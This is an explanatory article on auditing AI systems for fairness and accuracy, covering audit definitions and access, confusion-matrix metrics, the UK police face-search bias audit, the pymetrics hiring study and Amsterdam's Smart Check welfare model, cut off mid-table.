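# Auditing AI systems for fairness, accuracy and transparency, and their outputs for errors, harmful suggestions and data leaks

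## What an AI audit is and what it measures

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against a claim, expectation or standard. The system may be a model that ranks job applicants, an alarm that warns nurses about a patient, or a chatbot that answers the public's questions. Auditors may check it against a seller's claim ("no bias against women"), a law, or something people take for granted, such as that a chatbot will not reveal a stranger's medical file. They collect evidence on whether the system meets that standard and report to people who can act on the findings.

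This wording follows *Auditing AI*, a short book that MIT Press published in 2026. Its eleven authors, who write as the Marquand House Collective, include policymakers, lawyers and computer scientists. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes their definition: a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to a system. *Auditing AI* (2026), a review on the website of the academic network HASTAC, describes one of the book's cases, a system called LYFT for ranking patients who need a kidney transplant. The auditors asked which statistical predictors the ranking used and how its designers had chosen them, and measured how results differed by age, gender, geography and race.

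Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, apply a stricter test. They count an evaluation as an audit only if it has a specific, named target, is done by people separate from those who built the system, and serves accountability, meaning that someone will use it to reach a judgement with consequences. A fairness study of a model that researchers trained for that study fails this test. An evaluation by a separate team inside the developer can pass, and Diakopoulos agrees that the team's independence and power are what matter. He suggests calling a product team's checks on its own product "evaluation" or "assurance" instead.

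Benchmarks, impact assessments and certification are often called audits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which developers use to compare models. It doesn't need a claim to check, and the model tested may not be the product people use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) treats one kind of audit, the functional audit, as a benchmark extended into real use to check whether the system still works as intended. An impact assessment is a forecast of whom a system may affect and how, usually written by the organisation that plans to build or use it. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that laws use "audit" both for this kind of self-assessment and for a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. Certification is a formal declaration that a system conforms to a named standard, and it covers only that standard. An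 audit can supply the evidence for it. *Towards algorithm auditing* points out that assurance under one law does not show that a system complies with others.

In practice, the term "audit" is used more loosely than any of these definitions allow. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of AI systems built from several components. Fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification, and over 66% of the "audits" were concepts or proposals.

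AI audits use a method that dates from the 1940s, when activists began visiting landlords to see whether they treated people of colour equally (Head and Metaxa, *AI Auditing*, a university lecture). After Britain and the United States outlawed housing discrimination in the 1960s, researchers sent white English, Black English and immigrant applicants to apply for the same homes and jobs. Later researchers applied by post instead. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. In a paired test like this, the auditor gives the same decision-maker two inputs that differ in one attribute and looks for a consistent difference in the replies. A name can signal class as well as race, so even a careful pair may differ in more than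 one way. Airlines had already audited software before that study, gathering data on SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, because their flights kept going missing from its search results. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with Danaé Metaxa, calls this one of the earliest known AI audits. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names and found that Google's advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record beside Black-sounding ones.

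### Who audits, when, and with what access

The developer's own staff can audit a system. They usually see the most of it, but they also have the most to lose if the audit finds problems. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that companies seldom share the results of internal audits and that outsiders do not find them credible. A client, such as a hospital that has bought a model, can test it on its own cases but may know little about how the vendor built it. Researchers, journalists, charities and audit firms can audit as independent parties. Regulators can audit systems themselves or delegate the work. Under the EU's AI Act, member states designate "notified bodies", independent organisations that check whether certain high-risk systems meet the law's requirements before they go on the market.

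Researchers use the labels "internal" and "external" inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call a hired audit firm internal because it has a contract with the company it audits, while Verma and colleagues call such a firm external because its auditors are not the company's staff. The term "third-party auditor" avoids some of this confusion because it means an auditor independent of both the developer and the organisation using the system. It does not cover who pays the auditor, which is worth checking for each audit.

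What an auditor can learn depends on when the audit takes place. Before deployment, auditors must guess how people will use the system, but they can catch a rare and serious failure before it hurts anyone. After deployment, they can study what the system actually did, though the damage may already have spread. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

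With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal values or its weights, the numbers set by training. For example, Diakopoulos notes that having the weights helps an auditor find out whether further training would remove a chatbot's safeguards, because the auditor can do that training and check. He also lists "outside-the-box" information, such as the data the developer trained on.

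Because Sweeney had only black-box access, her study could not establish whether Google aimed the arrest advertisements at Black-sounding names on purpose. Stanford HAI's *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022) suggests that users might instead have clicked on the advertisements more often after searching for such names, and the system might have responded by showing them more. Either cause could produce the same outputs. Metaxa describes AI audits as typically done from outside, without the audited company's consent, whereas a company under financial audit must hand over its books. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to give auditors similarly deep, secure access, and Metaxa also hopes that regulators will make companies cooperate.

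### Decisions and outputs

One of the two broad things that audits study is a model's decisions, together with the documents that describe the model. Auditors test the decisions for fairness, by checking whether groups of people fare differently, and for accuracy, by measuring how often the model is right. They test the documents for transparency, which Verma and colleagues define as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency from explainability, which means making the decision process understandable to people. A company can publish a lot of information about a model even if nobody can explain its individual decisions.

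The other kind of audit, an output audit, checks what a system says or produces for false information, harmful suggestions and leaked data. Metaxa's group ran one on abortion law. They built a reference set of the law in every US state, including details such as the week of pregnancy and exceptions for sexual assault. They then asked chatbots questions that real people might ask and compared thousands of answers with the reference set. Average accuracy was about 78%, but it was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota. It was generally lower in states with more restrictive laws, where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

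An auditor judges an AI system's output against a reference answer, called the ground truth. For a loan decision, this may be a record of whether the borrower repaid. For a paragraph of advice, a person or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) has to decide whether the text agrees with the reference. The auditor of a chatbot also has to choose which questions to ask from an unlimited number. A percentage from an output audit therefore describes the chatbot's answers to those questions, and it applies to real use only as far as the questions resemble what people type.

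A model can also behave well by itself and badly in a product. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes three linked audits: one of the company's governance, one of the model before release, and one of each application built on it.

### The four outcomes and what auditors compute from them

Most of the numbers in an audit of decisions come from one small table. Suppose a hospital uses a model to offer patients a place in an extra-care programme. In this invented example, an auditor takes 1,000 patients and finds from their later records that 100 of them needed the programme. A "positive" is a patient who needed the programme, and a "flagged" patient is one the model offered a place.

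| | Model offers a place | Model offers no place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs extra care | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Patient does not need it | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Five measures follow from it:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients in need whom the model catches: 80 ÷ 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients not in need whom the model correctly leaves unflagged: 810 ÷ 900 = 90%.
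- The false positive rate is the share of patients not in need whom the model wrongly flags: 90 ÷ 900 = 10%. It is always 100% minus the specificity.
- Precision is the share of flagged patients who really are in need: 80 ÷ 170, or about 47%.
- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here a place: 170 ÷ 1,000 = 17%.

A vendor could truthfully advertise this model as 89% accurate, because it gets 890 of the 1,000 patients right. But a model that offered nobody a place would get 900 right and score 90%, so auditors rarely measure overall accuracy alone.

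Precision also depends on how many people in the sample need care. If 300 of the 1,000 patients needed care, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would flag 240 patients correctly and 70 wrongly, and precision would rise from 47% to 77% with no change to the model. A precision figure from one hospital is therefore of limited use to another unless need is about equally common in both.

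To test fairness, auditors compute the same measures for each group and compare them. Suppose 600 of the patients live in the city and 400 in the countryside, and the model offers places to 120 of the city patients and 50 of the rural ones. The selection rates are 20% and 12.5%, and the difference of 7.5 percentage points is the demographic parity gap. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.625, which would fall below the four-fifths (0.8) rule of thumb used in US hiring. When being flagged is unfavourable, as in fraud detection, the selection rate is the share of people who are not flagged.

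Many models produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold that turns it into a yes or no. With a stricter threshold, the hospital's model might catch 60 patients in need and wrongly flag only 30 others, which would raise precision to 67% and lower sensitivity to 60%. If the score is a probability, auditors can also check its calibration. Of the patients the model gives a 30% chance of needing care, about 30 in 100 should turn out to need it.

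### One audit from claim to remedy

British police can search for a suspect's face among more than 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the search software. The laboratory neither built the software nor uses it, but the Home Office, its client, provides the database to the police.

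The audit started from the expectation that the search should be accurate, and about equally accurate for everyone. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) set out to assess both for one version of one product, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The vendor had reached version 5.9 and told Biometric Update that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias. But the laboratory's findings apply to the version the police were using, and so the one that matters to a person facing arrest.

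A face search can miss a person who is in the database, or it can return a candidate when the person is not there. The second error brings an innocent person to an investigator's attention. Its frequency is called the false positive identification rate, the face-search version of the false positive rate above.

The auditor needs photographs of people known to be in the database and of people known to be absent from it, with identities established independently of the face recognition software under test. Each photograph also needs a label for sex, age and ethnicity. The sample must be large because false matches can be rare. If the software returns a false match in 4 of every 10,000 searches, an auditor who runs 1,000 searches will probably see none and could easily conclude that the problem does not exist.

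The software scores how alike two faces are, and an officer sees only the candidates who score above a threshold. At a lower threshold, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the laboratory found a false positive identification rate of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so roughly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances". That may be fair, since the gap depends on the threshold, but it makes it crucial to know which threshold is in daily use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell them.

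The same two journalists reported that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, from an earlier review by the laboratory. Their council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about lost leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The drop is weak evidence for the complaint, because the figures count all possible matches and don't separate correct matches lost from false matches avoided, as the four-outcome table does. As for harm from false matches, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match.

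The findings became public only in December 2025, when the Home Office published a summary (2025). Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias just the week before. In a statement (2025), it said it was "disappointing" that it had not been told earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

As a longer-term remedy, the Home Office bought a new algorithm to replace the software. It says the new algorithm has "no statistically significant bias", and it had the National Physical Laboratory test the algorithm intended for its new national face-matching service. The strength of the Home Office's claim depends on the sample size, since a difference between groups can fail to reach statistical significance because it is tiny or because the test included too few searches to detect it.

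In November 2026 police inspectors reported that the facial recognition algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian coverage. They also found investigators who did not know that a match is a lead to follow up, not evidence, and officers who had uploaded blurred photographs or pictures with several faces. The inspectors found these mistakes by police by auditing how the algorithm was used, and testing the algorithm alone could not have revealed them. Earlier that month the government had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of such tools (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

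## Fairness: hiring software checked job by job

A company that sells hiring software may build a separate model for every job its clients want to fill, whereas the National Physical Laboratory had a single search program to test. An auditor of hiring software therefore has to choose between checking each job's model separately and checking them all together. For the American vendor pymetrics, the two methods produced opposite results.

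For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them very large firms. pymetrics shared the data voluntarily. It could read the paper 30 days before publication and remove confidential company information, but it could not veto the findings.

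### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games. One involves popping balloons, which pymetrics uses to measure appetite for risk. Others measure traits such as planning ability, processing speed and altruism. The software turns the way applicants play into numbers, and a model built for the job they are applying for turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The model doesn't use the applicant's name, race or résumé.

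To build the model, pymetrics asks the employer to choose at least 50 people who already do the job, and they play the same games as the applicants. The training software then looks for how their play differs from that of random people in pymetrics' database. A high score therefore means an applicant plays like the employer's chosen staff. Whether the applicant would also do the job well depends on how much the games reveal and how well the employer chose.

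The software labels applications that score above 0.5 "recommend" and those that score below it "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications to a position get the second label. Recruiters are unlikely to read these because the average position attracts 2,404 applications, so Bommasani and colleagues count them as rejections. This is a simplification because some employers sort applicants into three or five bands instead. A recommendation means only that a human will look at the application.

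### The four-fifths rule and its significance test

US employment law forbids two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race or sex. Disparate impact, also called adverse impact, means using a procedure that looks neutral but selects one group at a much lower rate than another. Software can have a disparate impact even if it isn't given applicants' race.

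The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces this law, has long used the four-fifths rule to spot adverse impact. As Bommasani and colleagues apply the rule, a position fails only if it meets two conditions. The first is that a group's impact ratio, measured against the most-selected group, is below 0.8.

The second condition is that luck would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. The auditor checks this with a two-proportion z-test. Let s₁ be the selection rate of the most-selected group and n₁ its number of applicants, and let s₂ and n₂ be the same figures for the group of interest. The auditor first works out p, the selection rate of the two groups taken together, and then z:

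p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator of the second formula estimates how much the two rates would typically differ by chance in samples of this size. If both groups had the same chance of selection, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time, so a z at least that far from zero counts as statistically significant.

An auditor needs both conditions. Suppose a model recommends 3 of 10 Black applicants and 24 of 40 white ones. The impact ratio of 0.5 suggests a large disparity, but z is only 1.7, and a few different applicants could have closed the gap. With hundreds of thousands of applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant.

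### How a pooled figure hides a failing job

Consider an invented vendor that screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 300 of 400 (75%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0.87 (white to Black) | 2.0 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.50 (Black to white) | 5.4 |
| Both jobs pooled | 330 of 500 (66%) | 305 of 500 (61%) | 0.92 (white to Black) | 1.6 |

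Job B fails because its model recommends Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants, a gap far too large to be due to chance. In the z formula, p is 270 ÷ 500 = 0.54 and the denominator is 0.0557, so z is 0.30 ÷ 0.0557 = 5.4. Job A passes. White applicants do slightly worse there, and the difference is just significant (z = 2.0), but the ratio of 0.87 is within the rule.

The pooled row passes on both conditions, and an auditor who saw only that row would conclude that the vendor slightly favours Black applicants. This is because most Black applicants applied for job A, where the model recommends most people of either race, while most white applicants applied for job B. Black applicants' high pass rate in job A outweighs the results for the 100 Black applicants for job B.

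The pymetrics records show the same kind of masking. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3 = 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. It passes only on the size of the ratio, because the difference between the two rates is statistically significant. With roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants and more than 600,000 from white applicants, z is about 40.

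When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, many failed:

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions that fail, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions that fail, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
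| Share of the group's applications that went to positions failing after correction | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

The number of positions tested is well below 1,746 because the researchers left out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

The correction is needed because an auditor who tests 772 positions at the 5% level should expect dozens of significant gaps even if every model is fair. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which ranks the results from least to most likely to be luck and sets a threshold for each rank, stricter than 5% for nearly all of them. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5%. The correction removed nearly all the failures for Hispanic applicants, which suggests that many of those were noise, but 82 of the 136 failures for Black applicants remained.

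The corrected count may still be slightly too high, because the comparison group is whichever of the four had the highest rate at that position, and the highest of several noisy rates is often high partly by luck. However, Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected count may matter just as much to a regulator, who can pick out one suspicious position without testing hundreds.

The 25.87% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to failing positions (39,986 applications). Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own plain-language summary, mistakenly gives it as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions. That share is higher, at 30.7%. Neither percentage measures how many people the software turned down because of a racial gap. The closest estimate is that, if the failing positions had recommended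 Black applicants at the top group's rate, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications, about 7% of all those that Black applicants sent. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320 applications.

Stanford HAI explains the masking with a model that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs, like the invented vendor above. The real records probably contain few reversals that large, since only four positions failed for white applicants after correction. More often, it seems, wide gaps at a minority of positions were hidden by averaging them with modest gaps at many others. Fewer than a quarter of the failing positions account for 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants, so the problem was concentrated in some large recruitment drives.

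Grouping the positions by occupation does little to reveal which ones fail. In computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 needed to pass, yet one in six positions failed. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with an average below 0.8, and it had only eight testable positions for Black applicants. Gaps between men and women were rare. After correction, 17 positions failed for women and one for men.

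Nobody has established why games with no questions about race produce racial gaps. In an interview with the researchers, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana guesses that some ways of playing work as proxies for race. She repeats a friend's remark that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal, which could affect how they play the balloon game. Another possible explanation is that the employees whose play trains each model are not a diverse group. Both explanations are plausible, but the records aren't enough to test them.

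### Why earlier audits cleared the same vendor

Researchers at pymetrics had already published an analysis of the company's selection rates and found no gap large enough to attract legal scrutiny. They reported averages across positions, which Bana considers the main reason their result differed from the new study's. Bana adds that they also drew on far fewer positions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, likewise attributes the disagreement to what the company chose to measure rather than to its arithmetic. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to his request for comment.

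US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job because they are meant to catch employers that discriminate when filling a job. A vendor with 156 clients serves many employers, and its applicants go through the hiring process for a particular job, not an average across clients. There therefore seems to be a strong case for testing job by job, though the pooled figure is still worth reporting to describe the vendor's whole business. However, guidance for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring software, appears to call for pooling a vendor's data from different employers.

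An outside audit had also cleared pymetrics. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports on an audit that a Northeastern University team carried out in the summer of 2020. The team had far more access to the software than Bommasani and colleagues did later. pymetrics gave them its source code and eight notebooks, the working files in which its data scientists build models. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from completed client projects. pymetrics picked five of the seven at random from recent work and a sixth because the client had asked for unusual changes. Only the seventh came with the data behind it, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

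The auditors checked the narrow claim that the company's process produces models that satisfy the four-fifths rule before anyone uses them. The code calculated the impact ratio correctly, and the training data contained no information on race or sex. When the auditors acted as a dishonest client and fed in manipulated employee data, every path through the code still ended with the fairness test. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading a model without checking it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable.

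Some groups skipped more games than others, and pymetrics replaced the missing values with the median, which could have distorted the comparison between groups. The auditors tried several other replacement methods, and the model passed with all of them except at very strict cut-offs. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

That conclusion is compatible with the later one because the two teams tested the models on different people. The company's fairness test used a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group. Bommasani and colleagues looked at the actual applicants. Black applicants for a banking job in London may play the games differently from the Black players in the reference group, and white applicants may differ from the white players in it, so a model can pass the company's test but fail when tested on applicants.

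Wilson and colleagues saw this risk and wrote that they could not directly audit whether the reference group resembled real applicants. They took some comfort from the company's promise to retest each model on real applicants and replace any that failed, but the contract left those later tests out of the audit. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) repeated that it made "frequent checks" on real applicants. The 82 failing positions raise doubts about how well those checks worked, but they don't prove that the company ignored a failure, because four years of records would include any model it later withdrew.

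Under the contract, the auditors also agreed not to challenge the use of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. The reason given for excluding combined groups was that the EEOC did not treat them as protected categories. When Bommasani and colleagues treated Black women as a separate group, they found that 44% of Black women's applications had gone to positions that failed for them. Part of that increase comes from the method, because the comparison is now with the highest of eight groups instead of four.

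pymetrics paid for the 2020 audit, and several of its staff are named as authors of the paper. The auditors tried to protect their independence. The money went to the university as a grant, it arrived before they delivered any findings, and they kept the last word on the text, although the company had 30 days to fix a problem before they could make it public. Nothing in the paper suggests that the payment changed the results. The agreed scope probably mattered more, because it left out the real applicants among whom the later study found the failures. A client who read that the product had "passed the audit" could easily have missed that.

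### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues used the same records to examine a harm that can occur even without racial disparities. If many employers buy software from the same vendor, an applicant may get the same result from all of them. The researchers call it systemic rejection when the software does not recommend an applicant for any of the positions they applied to.

This could happen in two ways. First, 42 models were each used by more than one company, and the few people who applied to two companies with the same model would have received the same score twice. The second way is more common and comes from pymetrics storing an applicant's game results and reusing them for up to 330 days. Even different models then score the person on the same performance, and models that weigh it similarly will tend to give similar results.

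Some people would be rejected everywhere even if employers decided independently, so Bommasani and colleagues compared the observed rate with the rate expected by chance. Suppose three positions have rejection rates of 50%, 40% and 30%. If the decisions were independent, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of people who applied to all three would be rejected from all three. The researchers did this calculation for the positions each person had applied to and averaged the results.

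For every number of applications, the share of people who got no recommendation was higher than chance predicted. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got none, whereas chance alone would produce roughly 3% if every position rejected the average 41.8%. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got none. Accounts of the study often cite this 4% figure, but it describes only about 21 of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. The pattern could not appear among the 84% of applicants who applied to only one position.

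The excess might come from sharing a vendor, or from some applicants being weaker than others. Ten careful recruiters working independently would all reject a candidate who was wrong for all ten jobs. Bommasani and colleagues try to address this with data from an experiment in which Patrick Kline and two colleagues sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to the share expected by chance.

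The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had no strong or weak candidates to agree about. Real applicants differ, so any competent screening would link their outcomes to some extent. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding on systemic rejection. The evidence shows that the outcomes are linked, and the reuse of game results is a good reason to expect that, but how much of the excess is due to the shared vendor remains unknown.

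They also ran an experiment that would be impossible with human recruiters. A model always gives the same output for the same input, so pymetrics could run its models on people who had never applied for the jobs in question. It used 495 models to score a random sample of applicants, 939 of whom had usable results. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, so even the people who had been rejected everywhere they applied were acceptable to some of the vendor's clients. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers next considered only jobs that shared some applicants with the ones each person had chosen. Within that range, an applicant would have to be scored by 25 models to bring the risk of rejection by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

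### What the records cannot settle

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because it leaves some affected people uncounted and many positions with too few applicants to test. They are right about the totals, but the measured gap at any one position could be too large or too small if people who state their race tend to play differently from people who don't.

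The data are also old. They end in December 2022, a few months after Harver acquired pymetrics, and are not direct evidence about the models Harver sells today. They don't show how other vendors' software behaves either, especially software that reads résumés.

A position can fail the check without the employer having broken the law. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but an employer may defend a procedure by showing that the job requires it. The records are not enough to determine whether a fairer model would have served the employer as well. Many of the positions may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule serves here as a measure of gaps, and most of the results are not findings about legal liability.

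Its official standing in the United States is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the federal government, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal results whatever their intentions. The EEOC has since moved to withdraw them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep checking for adverse impact, since they will still face liability for it after the guidelines are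 withdrawn.

The largest gap in the evidence is that neither the 2020 audit nor the later study tested whether people with high scores become better employees. If they do, an employer has an argument for keeping a model that fails the four-fifths rule, and some of the repeated rejections may be reasonable. If they don't, the software rejects people for no good reason, whatever its impact ratio. In Smith, Bana recommends that employers test this by letting a random subset of applicants past the software regardless of their scores and seeing how they fare. She suggests repeating the test regularly, because the work is likely to change faster than the model.

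## Competing definitions of fairness: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The four-fifths rule compares how often a procedure selects people from each group, but does not measure whether those selections were correct. This is a serious gap when a city screens welfare applications for errors, because being investigated is much worse for an applicant who made none. Several other definitions of fairness account for correctness, but a model can rarely satisfy all of them at once. Amsterdam had to choose one for Smart Check, a model it built to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate.

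The city had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm had drawn up risk profiles and the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. In 2020, a court had ruled that SyRI, another Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers have written a great deal about such systems but have seldom evaluated them independently in use. Smart Check is an exception, because the newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated it with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and published the findings in June 2025.

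Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city handed them over immediately. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this was the first arrangement of its kind. The journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences did not change the overall picture.

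### What Smart Check predicted

A caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found a problem. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

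The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It dropped age after criticism from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council nonetheless called for the project to end, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

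Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine". *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) explains that such a model scores each input and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each input contributed. How it arrives at the score for a single input remains hard to follow. Applications with a total above 0.56 went to the investigators. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register, one employee would then check whether the case needed investigating, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

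### Five questions an applicant might ask

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 to see how it would treat new applicants. Experts then re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports used the original model's counts for the four outcomes to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Each row below gives a different definition of fairness, which the model meets if the two percentages are equal. The sensitivity figures can be calculated from the others.

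| Definition | An applicant's question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | How likely is the model to flag someone from my group? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Equal false positive rates | If my application is in order, how likely is the model to flag me anyway? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Equal sensitivity | If my application has a serious error, how likely is the model to catch it? | 44% | 59% |
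| Equal precision | If the model flags me, how likely is it to be right? | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Equal false positive share | How likely is it that my application is in order and the model flags me? | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model failed all five, but the failures did not all disadvantage the same group. Among applicants with nothing wrong, non-Dutch people were far more likely to face an investigation. But when the model flagged a Dutch applicant, it was more likely to be mistaken, so someone who looked only at precision could conclude that it was unfair to Dutch people.

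Amsterdam chose the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number of people in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected precision because it considered that measure too narrowly concerned with the model's efficiency.

An auditor can calculate the false positive share, like precision, by checking only the flagged applications. The false positive rate and sensitivity also depend on whether anything was wrong with the applications the model didn't flag, and for those the city relied on its caseworkers' judgement.

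The false positive share also falls when fewer people in a group apply without errors, which is a weakness. If 90 of 100 applicants in a group had made an error, the model could flag all ten of the others and still have a false positive share of only 10%. The effect was milder in Amsterdam, where non-Dutch applicants did 29% worse than Dutch applicants by the city's measure, but 70% worse by the false positive rate. The false positive rate seems the better measure of how likely an applicant who has done everything correctly is to be flagged.

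### Why the definitions conflict

The conflict comes from base rates and can be derived by arithmetic on the four outcomes. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who are actually positive, which here means the share of applicants whose applications need investigating.

In a group of N people, pN are positive, and the model catches sensitivity × pN of them. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so for every correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who did nothing wrong gives the false positive rate (FPR):

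FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

If two groups have the same precision and the same sensitivity but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. Take two invented groups of 1,000 applicants, with base rates of 20% and 40%, and a model with precision and sensitivity of 60% in both:

| | Group with base rate 20% | Group with base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
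| Applications with an error | 200 | 400 |
| Errors the model catches | 120 | 240 |
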